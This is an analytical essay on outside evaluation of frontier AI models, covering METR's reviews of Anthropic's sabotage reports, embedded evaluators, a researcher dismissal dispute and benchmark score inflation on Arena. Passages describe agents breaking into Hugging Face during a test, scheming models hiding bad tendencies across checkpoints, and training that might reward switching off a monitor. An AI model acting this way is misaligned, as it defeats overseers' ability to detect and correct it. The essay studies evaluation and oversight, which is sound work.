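METR (2025) received drafts of Anthropic's pilot report on whether Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might sabotage people's work, both with and without the redactions, so it could compare what the public would read with what Anthropic had written. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), about Claude Opus 4.6, also discussed the redactions that Anthropic made for the public version. In both cases, METR had seen passages that Anthropic withheld from the public.

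Anthropic revised the Opus 4.6 report while METR was reviewing it. METR (2026) published separate reviews of the version dated 11 February and the version it received on 3 March, with an appendix on how the reviews differed. It did the same in May for the section on automated research and development in Anthropic's February Risk Report. This time METR (2026) advised readers to use the original review, because that review was based on the report as Anthropic first sent it.

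Publishing METR's reviews of both the first drafts and the corrected versions is useful because it shows roughly what the criticism changed. If METR had reviewed only the corrected versions, the public would have had no evidence that anything had been wrong. A reader could then have concluded that Anthropic's first drafts were reliable and that METR had little to add.

The reviews also differ in how critical they are. In March, METR thought that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence on sabotage clearly, though more analysis would have helped in places. In May it was much harsher. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its models inside the company, which METR thought showed little about the overall risk because the sample was too small, the questions were too coarse and their framing was poor. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", and had overlooked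 the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research well before it could do all of it.

METR said that on Anthropic's evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion that the risk was very low. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that appeared after Anthropic released Opus 4.6, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated research in any key field. This is a fair way to judge the risk in May, but it doesn't show that Anthropic had good enough evidence when it released the model in February.

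With an approval clause, the text might have been much less informative. The sentence "METR agrees that the risk is very low" would have been accurate but left out almost everything a reader needed to know.

METR's reviews came out too late for anyone to use on launch day. Anthropic launched Opus 4.6 on 5 February, and the reviews appeared on 12 March and 8 May. Reviews of two sections of the August 2026 Risk Report followed on 20 October and 5 November, according to METR's *Updates*. A thorough public review takes time, particularly if the developer revises its report along the way, so readers may have to choose between a short summary at launch and a fuller review some weeks later.

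### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also learn a lot from talking to a developer's staff, so it matters what the staff think they are allowed to say. That question became a public dispute in October 2026, after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to investigate independently.

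OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information and broken its trust. In a statement on 9 October, it added that a "thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI had told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct. OpenAI didn't disclose the specific violations or connect them to METR or the Hugging Face investigation.

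Korbak gave a different account. He said OpenAI had told him orally, but not in writing, that it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR. He wrote that talking to METR was his job.

In their 8 October letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni defended each person's conduct separately. They wrote that OpenAI was still developing its internal policies during the unprecedented Hugging Face investigation, and that Korbak had made every effort to follow the policies as they stood. Balesni had been working with people at other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. According to the letter, he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

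Wang's case had little to do with outside reviewers. She said OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. According to the letter, she had been given access for recruiting, had asked IT to remove it when she no longer needed it, and had then opened a sensitive message by accident. She reported this to the executive within minutes. The three also denied leaking information to *The Information*, a technology news site that had published an article about OpenAI's Astra model.

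OpenAI hasn't published the evidence that would settle the matter, and may have legal or privacy reasons not to. The two accounts could both be partly true. An employee could break a written rule while doing something that colleagues had long treated as normal, and OpenAI could object to how Korbak shared information with METR without objecting to his talking to METR. The case doesn't prove that OpenAI punishes people for helping evaluators, though OpenAI's denial doesn't rule that out.

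Whoever is right, other staff who aren't sure which conversations with METR are allowed will probably say less, and METR will then have less to publish. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. This would help whichever account is correct, and if the rules were already clear, writing them down for everyone would take OpenAI little effort.

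They also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to end its work with METR or restrict evaluators' access. That doesn't seem to have happened immediately. On 22 October METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's systems for monitoring its own agents. This is only modestly reassuring, because much of the work may have been done before the dismissals.

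### Who should have the last word

Developers have two good arguments for seeing a report before the public does. A report that explains how to get past a model's safeguards could help criminals, especially if the developer hasn't yet fixed the weakness. Reviewers may also misunderstand how a product works or test it with the wrong settings, and a false alarm on launch day could do a lot of damage before anyone corrected it.

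The risk that a review contains mistakes or reveals secrets doesn't justify giving the developer a general right to refuse publication. The developer should be able to read a draft and point out mistakes, which is how METR came to correct details in the *Frontier Risk Report*. If the developer and the reviewer still disagree, the developer can publish a reply. To protect secrets, the developer should be able to remove particular facts, or delay the description of a weakness until there is a fix, but this doesn't usually justify changing the reviewer's overall judgement.

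Reviewers sometimes find it hard to explain a judgement without revealing confidential information. For example, they may think a model is dangerous because of a new training method whose existence is confidential. A similar problem arose when METR assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, and the company cut most of the key evidence from the assessment as confidential. METR kept its independence, but readers had to take much of the assessment on trust. That is still better than trusting Anthropic alone, provided METR can say how much is missing.

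The harder objection to full editorial control is that, while outside review is voluntary, developers can choose not to invite reviewers whose terms they dislike. An evaluator that insists on full control may end up with nothing to publish. METR's silent exit was a response to this problem and may have persuaded companies to join that would otherwise have refused.

A better compromise would give the developer a fixed period, perhaps two weeks, to point out errors and mark secrets for removal. The reviewer could then publish, stating whether the removed material affected the conclusions. The developer would also have to name every outside reviewer on launch day, including any that had withdrawn or hadn't finished. Naming them then would reveal nothing about an unreleased model, and a developer that kept a review to itself would have to explain why.

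## Evaluators who work inside the company

Most of the reviewers described so far tested a nearly finished model and saw little of how the developer had trained it or was using it internally. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's. They can see far more than the other reviewers, but they also depend more on the company's goodwill.

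### Why a test of the finished model can come too late

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking part in a cybersecurity test. They were supposed to be isolated from one another, but METR's investigation in August found that hundreds of them had joined the attack.

In September Apollo Research used the incident to argue that tests of the final checkpoint come too late and that evaluators need to work inside the company. A model in internal use might also run on the company's computers without permission or corrupt the training of its successor. The danger depends partly on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every copy of a model and how staff respond to a warning, and a reviewer can't learn about these by questioning the model. A finished model may also recognise that it is in a test, which is why Apollo's attempt to assess Claude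 Opus 4.6 failed.

But the break-in doesn't show that an embedded evaluator would have prevented the attack. OpenAI's own staff didn't prevent it, though they presumably had at least as much access as an outsider would get. The strongest argument for using an outsider is that someone with no product to ship might have spent more time checking whether the agents were really isolated.

Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) makes a more general case that doesn't rely on the break-in. To escape detection in its final form, a scheming model must be good enough at choosing when to misbehave that it never does anything obviously bad while people are watching. Its reasoning must also be too hard to follow for anyone to work out what it would have done in other circumstances. An earlier checkpoint may be clumsier or easier to read. If a bad tendency appears halfway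 through training and then disappears, the final checkpoint may look the same whether the model lost the tendency or learned to hide it. Apollo is very uncertain about all this and accepts that some scheming might be undetectable at every stage.

An evaluator inside the company could test a series of checkpoints, inspect the training data, or read the developer's record of what it changed during training and why. The record matters because developers keep correcting the problems they see. If engineers notice hostile-sounding reasoning, for example, they might train the model on examples of nicer reasoning. Doing this once is sensible, but after 20 rounds they may only have taught the model to write reasoning that doesn't alarm them. An evaluator who saw only the final model would have trouble telling whether this had happened.

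A developer's staff could do this work themselves, and they know their own training runs much better than outsiders do. But Apollo argues that these staff mostly look for faults that make the product worse, which well-hidden scheming might not do. For the same reason, Apollo doubts that developers will value these assessments as help with debugging. It does think the assessments needn't delay the launch, because evaluators can work while the model is still training.

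### The September pledges

In September 2026 Amodei proposed embedded evaluators as a first step in pacing AI development. On 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged that his company would give independent evaluators "employee-like access" too. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, also cites statements by Elon Musk of xAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft. Some of the signatories run evaluation organisations, which could get more work if companies kept these promises.

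Apollo Research welcomed the pledges but warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that they "may not amount to much" if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if companies gave their findings little weight.

Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator on 18 September and announced METR's access on 15 October. OpenAI set out four areas and seven principles for outside assessors on 22 September. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), one principle is that developers should have time to fix what assessors find before publication. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo, METR and two newer partners, Goodfire and Transluce. Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works, and Transluce is a nonprofit research lab that studies how models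 behave.

The table is based on the companies' and evaluators' announcements, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), and passages Mowshowitz quotes from OpenAI's post.

| Developer and evaluator | Scope and duration | Access | Publication and redaction | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Risk assessments | Six staff on site, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | METR publishes its findings without an Anthropic veto; Anthropic can redact within set categories | METR takes no funding from frontier labs, but uses some models free |
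| Anthropic and SecureBio | Evaluation; no details stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Anthropic and Accenture | Red teaming, alignment and safeguards; investment planned over five years | Comparable to an employee's | No agreed standard for reporting | Anthropic pays; Accenture is also a major user of its products |
| OpenAI and Apollo | Whether models covertly work against their developers; four months | Six staff, with selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records | Two public reports; OpenAI can request redactions | Has done joint research with OpenAI |
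| OpenAI and Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging training runs | Models' internal workings | Some findings public, but mainly for OpenAI's researchers | OpenAI reportedly considered buying it |
| OpenAI and METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a test of its monitoring may follow | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Not stated | As above |
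| OpenAI and Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests; six weeks from early December | A handful of models, plus selected tests and transcripts | Public report; OpenAI can request redactions; nothing on internal-only models | Takes no payment, but OpenAI approves its staff |

Goodfire's role is the least like an audit. Its findings are mainly for the OpenAI researchers who will use them to improve the models, and Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The work could still be valuable, because it sounds close to white-box testing.

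Within the training run it is assessing at OpenAI, METR can set its own priorities and change its experiments as it learns more, which a reviewer with a fixed list of tests can't do.

### What Apollo and Transluce can publish

Apollo plans two reports. One will cover whether training rewards subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine the methods that keep it, or its successors, aligned and under control. The other will cover testing, internal use and whether anyone could detect subversion from a model's reasoning. Each report will describe Apollo's methods, its conclusions and any questions it couldn't assess.

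OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how the redactions affect its conclusions and their ability to check them. It calls this right to explain its working conditions "meta-transparency". These terms are much better than the 2025 contract clauses that required reviewers to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing anything.

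Suppose Apollo discovers that a training exercise rewarded a model for switching off a monitor. OpenAI could ask Apollo to leave the design of the exercise and the transcripts out of its report because both are confidential. Apollo could still report that training had rewarded subversion and that OpenAI had removed the evidence from the report. Readers would learn the most important fact but would have to trust Apollo that it was true.

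The terms for conversations with staff are stricter. Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and honest mistakes, but a true and damaging remark may never reach the public if Apollo can't find records to support it.

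Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a more restrictive agreement. Transluce will have access to at least one internal-only model, including its raw chain of thought. It can't publish results about such models, but it can report alarming findings to OpenAI's managers and a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. This restriction is awkward because one of the main reasons to embed evaluators in a company is to examine models before release.

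The committee will at least receive Transluce's full, unredacted findings. Transluce can also take disputes about access or redactions to the committee, and it will report publicly which requests for further access OpenAI approved or declined.

### The Evaluator Forum's minimum conditions

The Forum's letter sets five conditions for credible embedded evaluation: independent evaluators, a range of expertise, transparency, protection from retaliation, and access equivalent to what the company's highly privileged employees have. No arrangement with published details clearly meets all five.

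Accenture has the most obvious problem with independence. The signatories say that an evaluator shouldn't have other significant commercial business with the company it evaluates. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Accenture already has the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Anthropic named Accenture the day the Forum published its letter. Anthropic will pay for the work directly, although it says that pooled or government money would be better and that neither exists yet. It deserves credit for admitting this, but the conflict of interest remains. Accenture may be large enough not to need the evaluation fees, but it would still have reason to avoid upsetting an important supplier.

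Both companies do better on the range of expertise. OpenAI has four evaluators with different specialities, and Anthropic has drawn on METR for dangerous capabilities, SecureBio for biology and Accenture for business use.

The signatories would allow redactions only temporarily and only to protect critical interests, such as intellectual property, privacy and security. Transluce's agreement lets OpenAI request the removal of "other non-public information", which could cover almost anything Transluce learns at OpenAI. Anthropic's categories for METR sound narrower, but Anthropic decides what falls within them. METR described the terms of its October assessment more broadly, saying Anthropic could redact any non-public information.

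Protection from retaliation is harder to judge. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, so an unwelcome report wouldn't cost it a fee. But its pilot lasts only six weeks, and the details of the broader assessment planned for early 2027 aren't final. OpenAI could respond to harsh criticism by offering less access next time, without breaking the current agreement. Longer contracts, or a rule that someone other than the developer decides whether to renew them, would give evaluators more protection.

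METR's arrangement at Anthropic comes closest to meeting the condition on access. OpenAI's arrangements don't meet it, and Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

### Has OpenAI kept Altman's promise?

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, thinks OpenAI's programme is much narrower than what Altman promised. She told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none had access to OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Apollo's evaluators can speak freely only with OpenAI employees on an approved list. If anyone else approaches them, they have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

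An evaluator doesn't know in advance who has noticed a problem. An engineer who has seen a monitor fail may not be on the list of staff approved to speak with the evaluator, and may be reluctant to talk if management knows about the conversation. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October could make staff more cautious.

Assessors can ask to speak to other employees and can seek official statements about things they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI said that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

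Companies have a reasonable case for starting cautiously. Apollo itself distinguishes secrets that are valuable only in bulk, such as training data, from secrets that fit into a few sentences, such as a new algorithm. A company can keep bulk data on its own computers and limit how much leaves them, but it can't make an evaluator forget an algorithm, and casual conversations and Slack messages are likely places to hear about one. For early projects, Apollo suggested sharing only the training data between two checkpoints that behave very differently, or studying an old training run whose secrets matter less.

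But a cautious pilot isn't what Altman promised, so OpenAI hasn't yet kept his pledge. Mowshowitz noted that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord and didn't mention the pledge. He hopes the programme will lead to fuller access. A schedule for removing the restrictions would make that easier to believe.

The restrictions may also affect what Apollo can conclude. One claim it will assess is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. A single example would disprove this, but finding none supports the claim only as far as Apollo has looked. Suppose, for illustration, that OpenAI has a million transcripts of internal use, and ten contain an attempt. If Apollo reads a random 10,000 and recognises every attempt it sees, it has only about a 10% chance of finding one. With 100,000, the chance is about 65%. A sample chosen by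 OpenAI could be more or less likely than a random one to include an attempt.

*Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported on 4 December that Nightingale researchers also think the limits could leave Apollo without a definitive finding. If that happens, Apollo's right to list the questions it couldn't answer will be especially useful.

### Access is not evidence

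Even if OpenAI gave evaluators everything Altman promised, they would still have to turn that access into reliable findings. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) examines how to make sure the results are useful.

Irene Solaiman, chief policy officer at Hugging Face, raised some practical concerns at a conference in October. She said that reviewers need expertise suited to the system they are testing, and that inconsistent methods make their results hard to compare. Testing an agent is harder than testing a model alone, because a better harness (the software around the model) could let a weaker model outperform a stronger one. An evaluator with full access to the model could therefore still misjudge the agent. Hugging Face was in early talks with Anthropic about evaluation work at the time, so Solaiman had a stake in the subject, though her points don't obviously favour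 her employer.

METR's October assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research shows that an evaluator with good access can still be left uncertain. Much of the evidence Anthropic later redacted had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret it. Being inside the company brought METR closer to Anthropic's own understanding, but that understanding was incomplete.

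Deeper access can also produce a report that shows readers less of the evidence. Two weeks before publishing that assessment, METR published a lighter review under older terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on Anthropic's internal risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but redacted nothing. It did cut most of the key evidence from the October assessment. The most likely explanation is that evaluators who see more secrets write reports with more secrets to remove. METR's table of the evidence it could and couldn't discuss is a good partial remedy, because readers can at least see what kind of evidence is missing.

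Under Apollo's principles, the developer states a specific safety claim and the evaluator tries to verify or falsify it. This can also make access more useful, because evaluators have a reason to ask for particular records and readers can judge whether those records were sufficient. But a developer may choose claims that are easy to defend, so evaluators should be able to add their own.

### Closeness and independence

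An evaluator who spends months in a developer's offices will understand its work better, but may also become less independent by coming to like the staff, adopting their assumptions or worrying about losing access. Suppose an outside evaluator would find 30% of serious faults and report them all, while an embedded evaluator would find 60%. The public would learn of fewer faults from the embedded evaluator only if that evaluator withheld more than half of what they found.

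The greater danger is that readers trust the embedded evaluator too much. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of having a serious fault. If the embedded evaluator reports nothing, readers who assume that evaluators report every fault they find should lower their estimate to about 9%. But if the evaluator keeps quiet about half the faults they find, the true chance is about 15%, the same as after a clean report from the less informed outsider.

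The developer benefits either way if the evaluator is frank in private, because it learns of roughly twice as many faults and can fix them before launch. Working inside the company is therefore more likely to improve an evaluator's private criticism than their public criticism, which may be one reason developers allow it.

In the one encouraging case so far, METR worked closely with Anthropic yet published an assessment that has prompted calls for new regulation, as NPR reported. It's too early to know whether evaluators will stay as frank after several years in the same offices. OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which should help if they stop evaluators from moving straight into jobs at the company they have just assessed.

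Anthropic has compared embedded evaluators with the examiners who work inside large banks. The comparison is useful, but bank examiners work for a public regulator and a bank can't remove them because it dislikes their conclusions, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI can decline to renew an evaluator's access. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. The most valuable change would be to let someone other than the developer decide whether an evaluator stays.

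## Private benchmark runs before launch

Embedded evaluators need weeks or months to reach a conclusion. A benchmark organisation can score an unreleased model much faster, because it gives every model the same tasks and needs only a connection to the developer's servers. Developers can also advertise a benchmark score more easily than a risk assessment, since a launch announcement can report that the new model ranked first.

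### From a private run to a launch-day score

The developer gives the organisation private access to the model, usually through an API, the interface that other companies' software uses. The organisation chooses the settings, such as how long the model may reason and which tools it may use. It then runs the tests, marks the answers and holds the result until the launch.

Anthropic gave Artificial Analysis access to Claude Fable 5 before the model's launch on 9 June 2026. That day, Artificial Analysis (2026) announced that the model had come first on its Intelligence Index, which combines ten tests, with a score of 64.9. The closest model from another developer, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, was about five points behind.

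A developer can use a run like this to learn where its model ranks before its rivals do, where the model is weak, and how much it costs to use. Fable 5, for example, set the highest score on only five of the ten tests. Running Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, cost about $2,200 with Fable 5, more than with any other model Artificial Analysis had evaluated. Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Fable 5.1 before its launch in September and found that the model cost 20% more per task than Fable 5, even though Anthropic had cut one of its prices by 75%. A developer that learns this a few days before launch can still change a price or a default setting, but it can't do much retraining.

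Benchmark organisations disagree about whether developers should use their tests to improve models. ARC Prize tells developers that its evaluations are not a development tool and that they shouldn't expect repeated rounds of feedback. Arena, a website where the public votes on models' answers, shares conversations from private tests with developers to help them improve their models, according to the rules in its *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*.

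ARC Prize and Arena also treat bad results differently. If ARC Prize tests a model before release, it publishes the result, even a poor one, no later than 30 days after the release, and sponsors can't delay it. This safeguard is important because AI labs are among ARC Prize's donors. Arena gives the results of an anonymous test only to the developer, then takes the model off the site.

Short deadlines affect benchmark organisations too. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported a record 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, its newest test, on the day Anthropic launched the model. But the testing window was so short that ARC Prize ran that test at only one of the two reasoning settings it was evaluating.

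### Why the best of many scores is too high

Arena shows a user two anonymous answers to the same prompt and asks which is better. It converts the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the gap in skill between two models determines how often one beats the other. On the usual scale, a model rated *d* points above its opponent should win this share of their contests:

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

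Two models with equal ratings should each win half the time. A lead of 20 points raises the share to about 53%.

Luck affects these ratings because the number of votes is limited. After 1,000 votes, the win rate of an average model has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. Near an even score, each percentage point corresponds to about seven rating points, so the rating has a random error, σ, of about 11 points. This estimate ignores ties and errors in the opponents' ratings. I round σ to 10 below.

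Suppose a developer privately tests 27 variants of a model, all with a true rating of 1200. Some will score above 1200 by luck and others below. If the errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score will average about 1220. A developer that publishes only that score gains about 20 points without improving the model.

| Equally good variants tested | Expected inflation of the best score | If σ is 10 points |
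|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56σ | 6 |
| 10 | 1.54σ | 15 |
| 27 | 2.00σ | 20 |
| 50 | 2.25σ | 22 |

Testing the chosen variant again with new voters removes the inflation, provided the site discards the old votes. The developer picked that variant because it was lucky with the first voters, but this luck has no effect on new ones, so its expected score in the second test is 1200. If the site combines 1,000 old votes with 2,000 new ones, about a third of the inflation, or 7 points, remains.

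Variants differ in quality, so part of the gain from choosing the best one is real. Suppose the variants' true ratings and the random error in their scores each have a standard deviation of 10. The observed scores then have a standard deviation of about 14, and the best of 27 will score about 28 points above the average. About half of that lead is luck, so a retest would remove only 14 points. Private testing can help a developer choose a better model, as long as the public score comes from new votes.

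### The 27 variants before Llama 4

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that private testing had distorted the rankings on Arena, then called Chatbot Arena. They combined records of about two million contests between 243 models from 42 providers, dating from January 2024 to April 2025. They also collected a sample of contests from the site in early 2025 to look for unreleased models. They found 27 private variants that they attributed to Meta, tested shortly before it launched Llama 4, and 10 that they attributed to Google. They attributed another 16 to Meta on Arena's leaderboard for models that interpret images, for a total of 43. They found none from academic labs.

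The researchers couldn't see the scores of Meta's variants, so they couldn't measure how much Meta had gained. They used a simulation to estimate the possible effect, but their paper gives two rather different results, a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another.

Arena replied that the researchers had chosen the spread of scores in the simulation arbitrarily. It estimated the actual effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said this would shrink to zero as new votes arrived. The calculation above gives about 14 points for the same case, so Arena's estimate is plausible. A gain of 100 points from 10 variants would require the variants to differ greatly in quality, in which case most of the gain would reflect real differences in quality.

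The researchers also ran an experiment in which they submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a small model from the AI company Cohere, without telling Arena that they were the same. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Arena objected that the margins of error overlapped, so the difference was only noise. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer that can publish the higher of two scores still benefits from the noise.

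In a second trial, two different variants of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. Testing different variants is closer to what a developer would do, and some of the gap was probably a real difference in quality.

Private tests also give developers data. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data on Arena. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena pointed out that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and that a language model judges the answers. Singh and colleagues said that ArenaHard and Arena scores usually agree closely, but that may not hold for a model trained on Arena-style questions. The experiment therefore shows that the data can help on a similar test, but it doesn't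 show how much the data would raise a rating based on human votes.

Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, while Arena relies on developers to supply it with models. The researchers and Arena also disagreed about whether the testing policy was secret. Arena said it had published its rules on unreleased models in March 2024 and that any developer could submit several variants. But it promised to say this explicitly in a future version, which suggests the rules hadn't been clear enough.

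Meta also entered a version of Llama 4 that differed from the one people could download, and retesting the entered version wouldn't have fixed that. An Arena statement quoted by Willison (2025) described the entered version as "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena said Meta should have made this clearer, and it added the downloadable version to its site.

### What Arena requires now

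In May 2025 LMArena (2025), as the site was then called, introduced a "provisional" label for models whose developers had tested more than 10 variants in parallel. The label stayed until the released model had 2,000 fresh votes. A developer that tested exactly 10 would have avoided it, despite an expected inflation of about 15 points in the example above. That September, according to LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site added a "preliminary" tag for any model it had tested anonymously before release, however many variants its developer had tried.

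Under the current rules, a model keeps the tag until it has "enough fresh votes", with no number specified. Developers may still test as many variants as the site can handle, withdraw one during testing and keep the results private. Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish every score permanently and suggested a limit of three variants at a time, but Arena has adopted neither proposal.

Arena has done more about the Llama 4 problem, in which the model on the leaderboard differed from the one released. A developer that wants a public score before the official release must confirm in writing that it will release an identical model. If the released version differs, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard until it can be retested.

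The preliminary tag is an improvement, though news reports on launch day may leave it out. It is also unclear from the rules whether Arena discards votes from before the release or only adds new ones to them. Arena can discard votes, since it recalculated Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards in July 2026 using only votes from 1 July onwards, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. If Arena counted only votes cast after release for every model it had tested privately, choosing the best variant would no longer inflate scores.

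### Two models under one name

Fable 5's scores were also hard to interpret, because some of the answers came from another model. Fable 5 didn't answer prompts that Anthropic's classifiers flagged. Depending on the settings, the user got either a refusal or an answer from Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model.

*Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter *The Batch*, explains that Anthropic's coding tool recorded the switch from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 in a separate log rather than in the answer. A tester who read only the answers would have attributed Opus 4.8's answers to Fable 5.

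Artificial Analysis (2026) turned the fallback on and counted all the answers. The fallback to Opus 4.8 occurred on about 8% of tasks, mostly science questions, whereas Anthropic said it happened in fewer than 5% of ordinary sessions. On a test of realistic office work, the rate was only 2%.

Vals AI, which tests models on business and academic tasks, found many refusals too. Its *Claude Fable 5* (2026) reported launch-day scores that included answers from Opus 4.8. According to *The Batch*, Vals AI also published scores with every refusal counted as a failure. The table also includes Agents' Last Exam, which gives models long tasks to complete by themselves.

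| Test | Treatment of flagged tasks | Score | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Opus 4.8's answers count | 64.9 | The two models working together |
| Vals Index | Opus 4.8's answers count | 75.14% | The two models working together |
| Vals Index | Refusals count as failures | 74.92% | Fable 5 for a customer with no fallback |
| GPQA Diamond, run by Vals AI | Opus 4.8's answers count | 93.18% | The two models on graduate-level science |
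| GPQA Diamond, run by Vals AI | Refusals count as failures | 55.56% | Fable 5 on the same questions with no fallback |
| Agents' Last Exam | Leaves them out | 22.8% | Fable 5 on the tasks it completed alone |
| Agents' Last Exam | Opus 4.8's work counts | 22.0% | The two models on all the tasks |

The fallback made almost no difference to the Vals Index, but on GPQA Diamond, counting refusals as failures took Fable 5 from second place to 94th. Opus 4.8 correctly answered 37.6% of the questions in Fable 5's place, which accounts for the gap between the two scores. A biology laboratory would need to take this into account, though a bank that wants a model to analyse company accounts could reasonably ignore it.

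Leaving out the flagged tasks changes the test, though it seems the fairest way to isolate Fable 5. If the flagged tasks are harder than the rest, Fable 5 will score higher than it would have on the whole test. Other models' scores are comparable only if the tester leaves out the same tasks for them. None of these scores measures what the underlying model could do without its classifiers. A test of Mythos 5, the more permissive version, could have come closer, but Anthropic hadn't released it to the public.

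The most useful report would give both scores and the number of tasks affected. OpenAI likewise recommends that evaluators state whether refusals affected a result and how many samples were involved. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reported all of this for Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line tasks. Fable 5.1 scored 85.02% with fallback to other models and 79.03% when Vals AI counted the 23 affected tasks, out of 267, as failures. The other models therefore solved about 16 of the 23.

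Launch-day scores can also become misleading later. In September, Artificial Analysis gave Fable 5.1 a score of 66 and listed Fable 5 at 62, a difference of about 4 points. Comparing Fable 5.1's score with the one Fable 5 received in June would show an improvement of only 1.1 points. Artificial Analysis had presumably changed its index between June and September.

### Secret questions and misuse monitoring

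ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 at launch because Anthropic would have kept ARC Prize's private questions for 30 days, under a rule that applied to all users of the model.

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives a good reason for the rule, which is that some attacks show up only across many requests. An attacker might send hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping that one will work. Each may look harmless alone, so Anthropic wants to analyse them together. Its staff can't read the stored text by default, though approved reviewers can see it if, for example, an automated system flags it.

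ARC Prize also had a good reason to refuse. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that ARC Prize reports top scores only on questions it keeps from the public, to reduce the risk that models have already seen them. Suppose a model can solve 40% of new puzzles but has memorised the answers to 10% of the test. It will score 46% (10% + 0.4 × 90%), and the tester may not be able to tell that memorisation added six points.

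Anthropic says it has never trained on business customers' data without permission, and there is no evidence that it would have trained on ARC Prize's puzzles. But ARC Prize requires zero data retention from every developer whose models it tests, and an exception for one would be unfair to the others. ARC Prize tested Anthropic's Opus 5 the following month, so it seems to have objected to data retention rather than to Anthropic.

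Developers have since proposed two technical remedies for business customers. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed a system that looks for misuse across several interactions without OpenAI keeping the prompts or answers. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that the system would send OpenAI only a narrow safety signal and was still being tested with early customers in August.

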